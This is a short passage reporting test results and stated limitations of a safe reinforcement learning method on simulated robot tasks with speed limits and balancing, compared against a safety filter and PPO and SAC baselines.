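Tests of the joint method covered eleven simulated tasks, eight with speed limits and three that involve balancing or walking. A second network learned to push the robot towards violations. Over five seeds and 300 test runs per seed, the highest average cost on any task was 0.03 per run, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between seeds. A conventional safety filter also had low costs, up to 0.35, but the joint method earned more reward on ten of the eleven tasks. Costs varied much more for versions of PPO and SAC with a multiplier and a limit of zero. On one speed-limited task, PPO's average was 153, with a standard deviation of 341.

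The safety proof applies to problems small enough for a table, and Rao and colleagues note that it no longer holds strictly with neural networks. They had to tune the constant by hand, and the method requires a continuous margin and full knowledge of the state. An average cost of 0.03 could mean a violation in up to three runs out of a hundred. If 1,500 runs produced no violations, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the hit probability is below about 0.2 per cent for the policies and disturbances tested.
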